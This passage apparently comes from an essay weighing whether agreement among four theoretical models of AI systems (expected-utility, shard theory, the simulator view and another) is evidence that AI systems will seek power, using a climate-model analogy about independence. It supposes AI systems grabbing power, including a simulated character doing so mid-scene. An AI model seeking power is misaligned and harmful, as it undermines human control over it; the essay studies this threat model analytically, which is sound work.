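Defenders of the argument from agreement can reply that the four models often contradict one another. Shard theorists dispute that an AI system has one ranking of outcomes, and janus denied that the network is an agent. Defenders can argue that if the models were copies of one another, they would agree on these questions too, so their agreement elsewhere must be some evidence.

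The reply shows that the models aren't copies, but not that they are independent about power-seeking. Two newspapers may disagree about every election and still print the same agency's weather forecast. If both predict rain, we have only one forecast. Similarly, Pennell and Reichler found that two climate models from one center had much the same errors in the northern hemisphere and quite different ones in the southern. Independence means that models reach their solutions in separate ways. As Pennell and Reichler also note, it "does not mean that models produce different solutions".

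Disagreement between the models can even weaken the case for power-seeking. The expected-utility model and shard theory can't both be complete accounts of the same AI system, so any derivation of power-seeking that relies on the mistaken one is unsound, even if its conclusion is true.

Disagreement between the models is more useful when it concerns a question close to the claim, and a suspected shared premise affects the answer. For example, an AI system that cares about nothing beyond its next few actions has little reason to seek power under the expected-utility derivation, but under the simulator view it could still play a character who grabs power in the middle of a scene. This difference shows that the simulator derivation doesn't rely on the premise of a long future. To test whether it also works without the premise that nothing outweighs the gain from power, we would have to consider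 a system with a strong aversion to taking power, but all four models predict that such a system will probably leave power alone.
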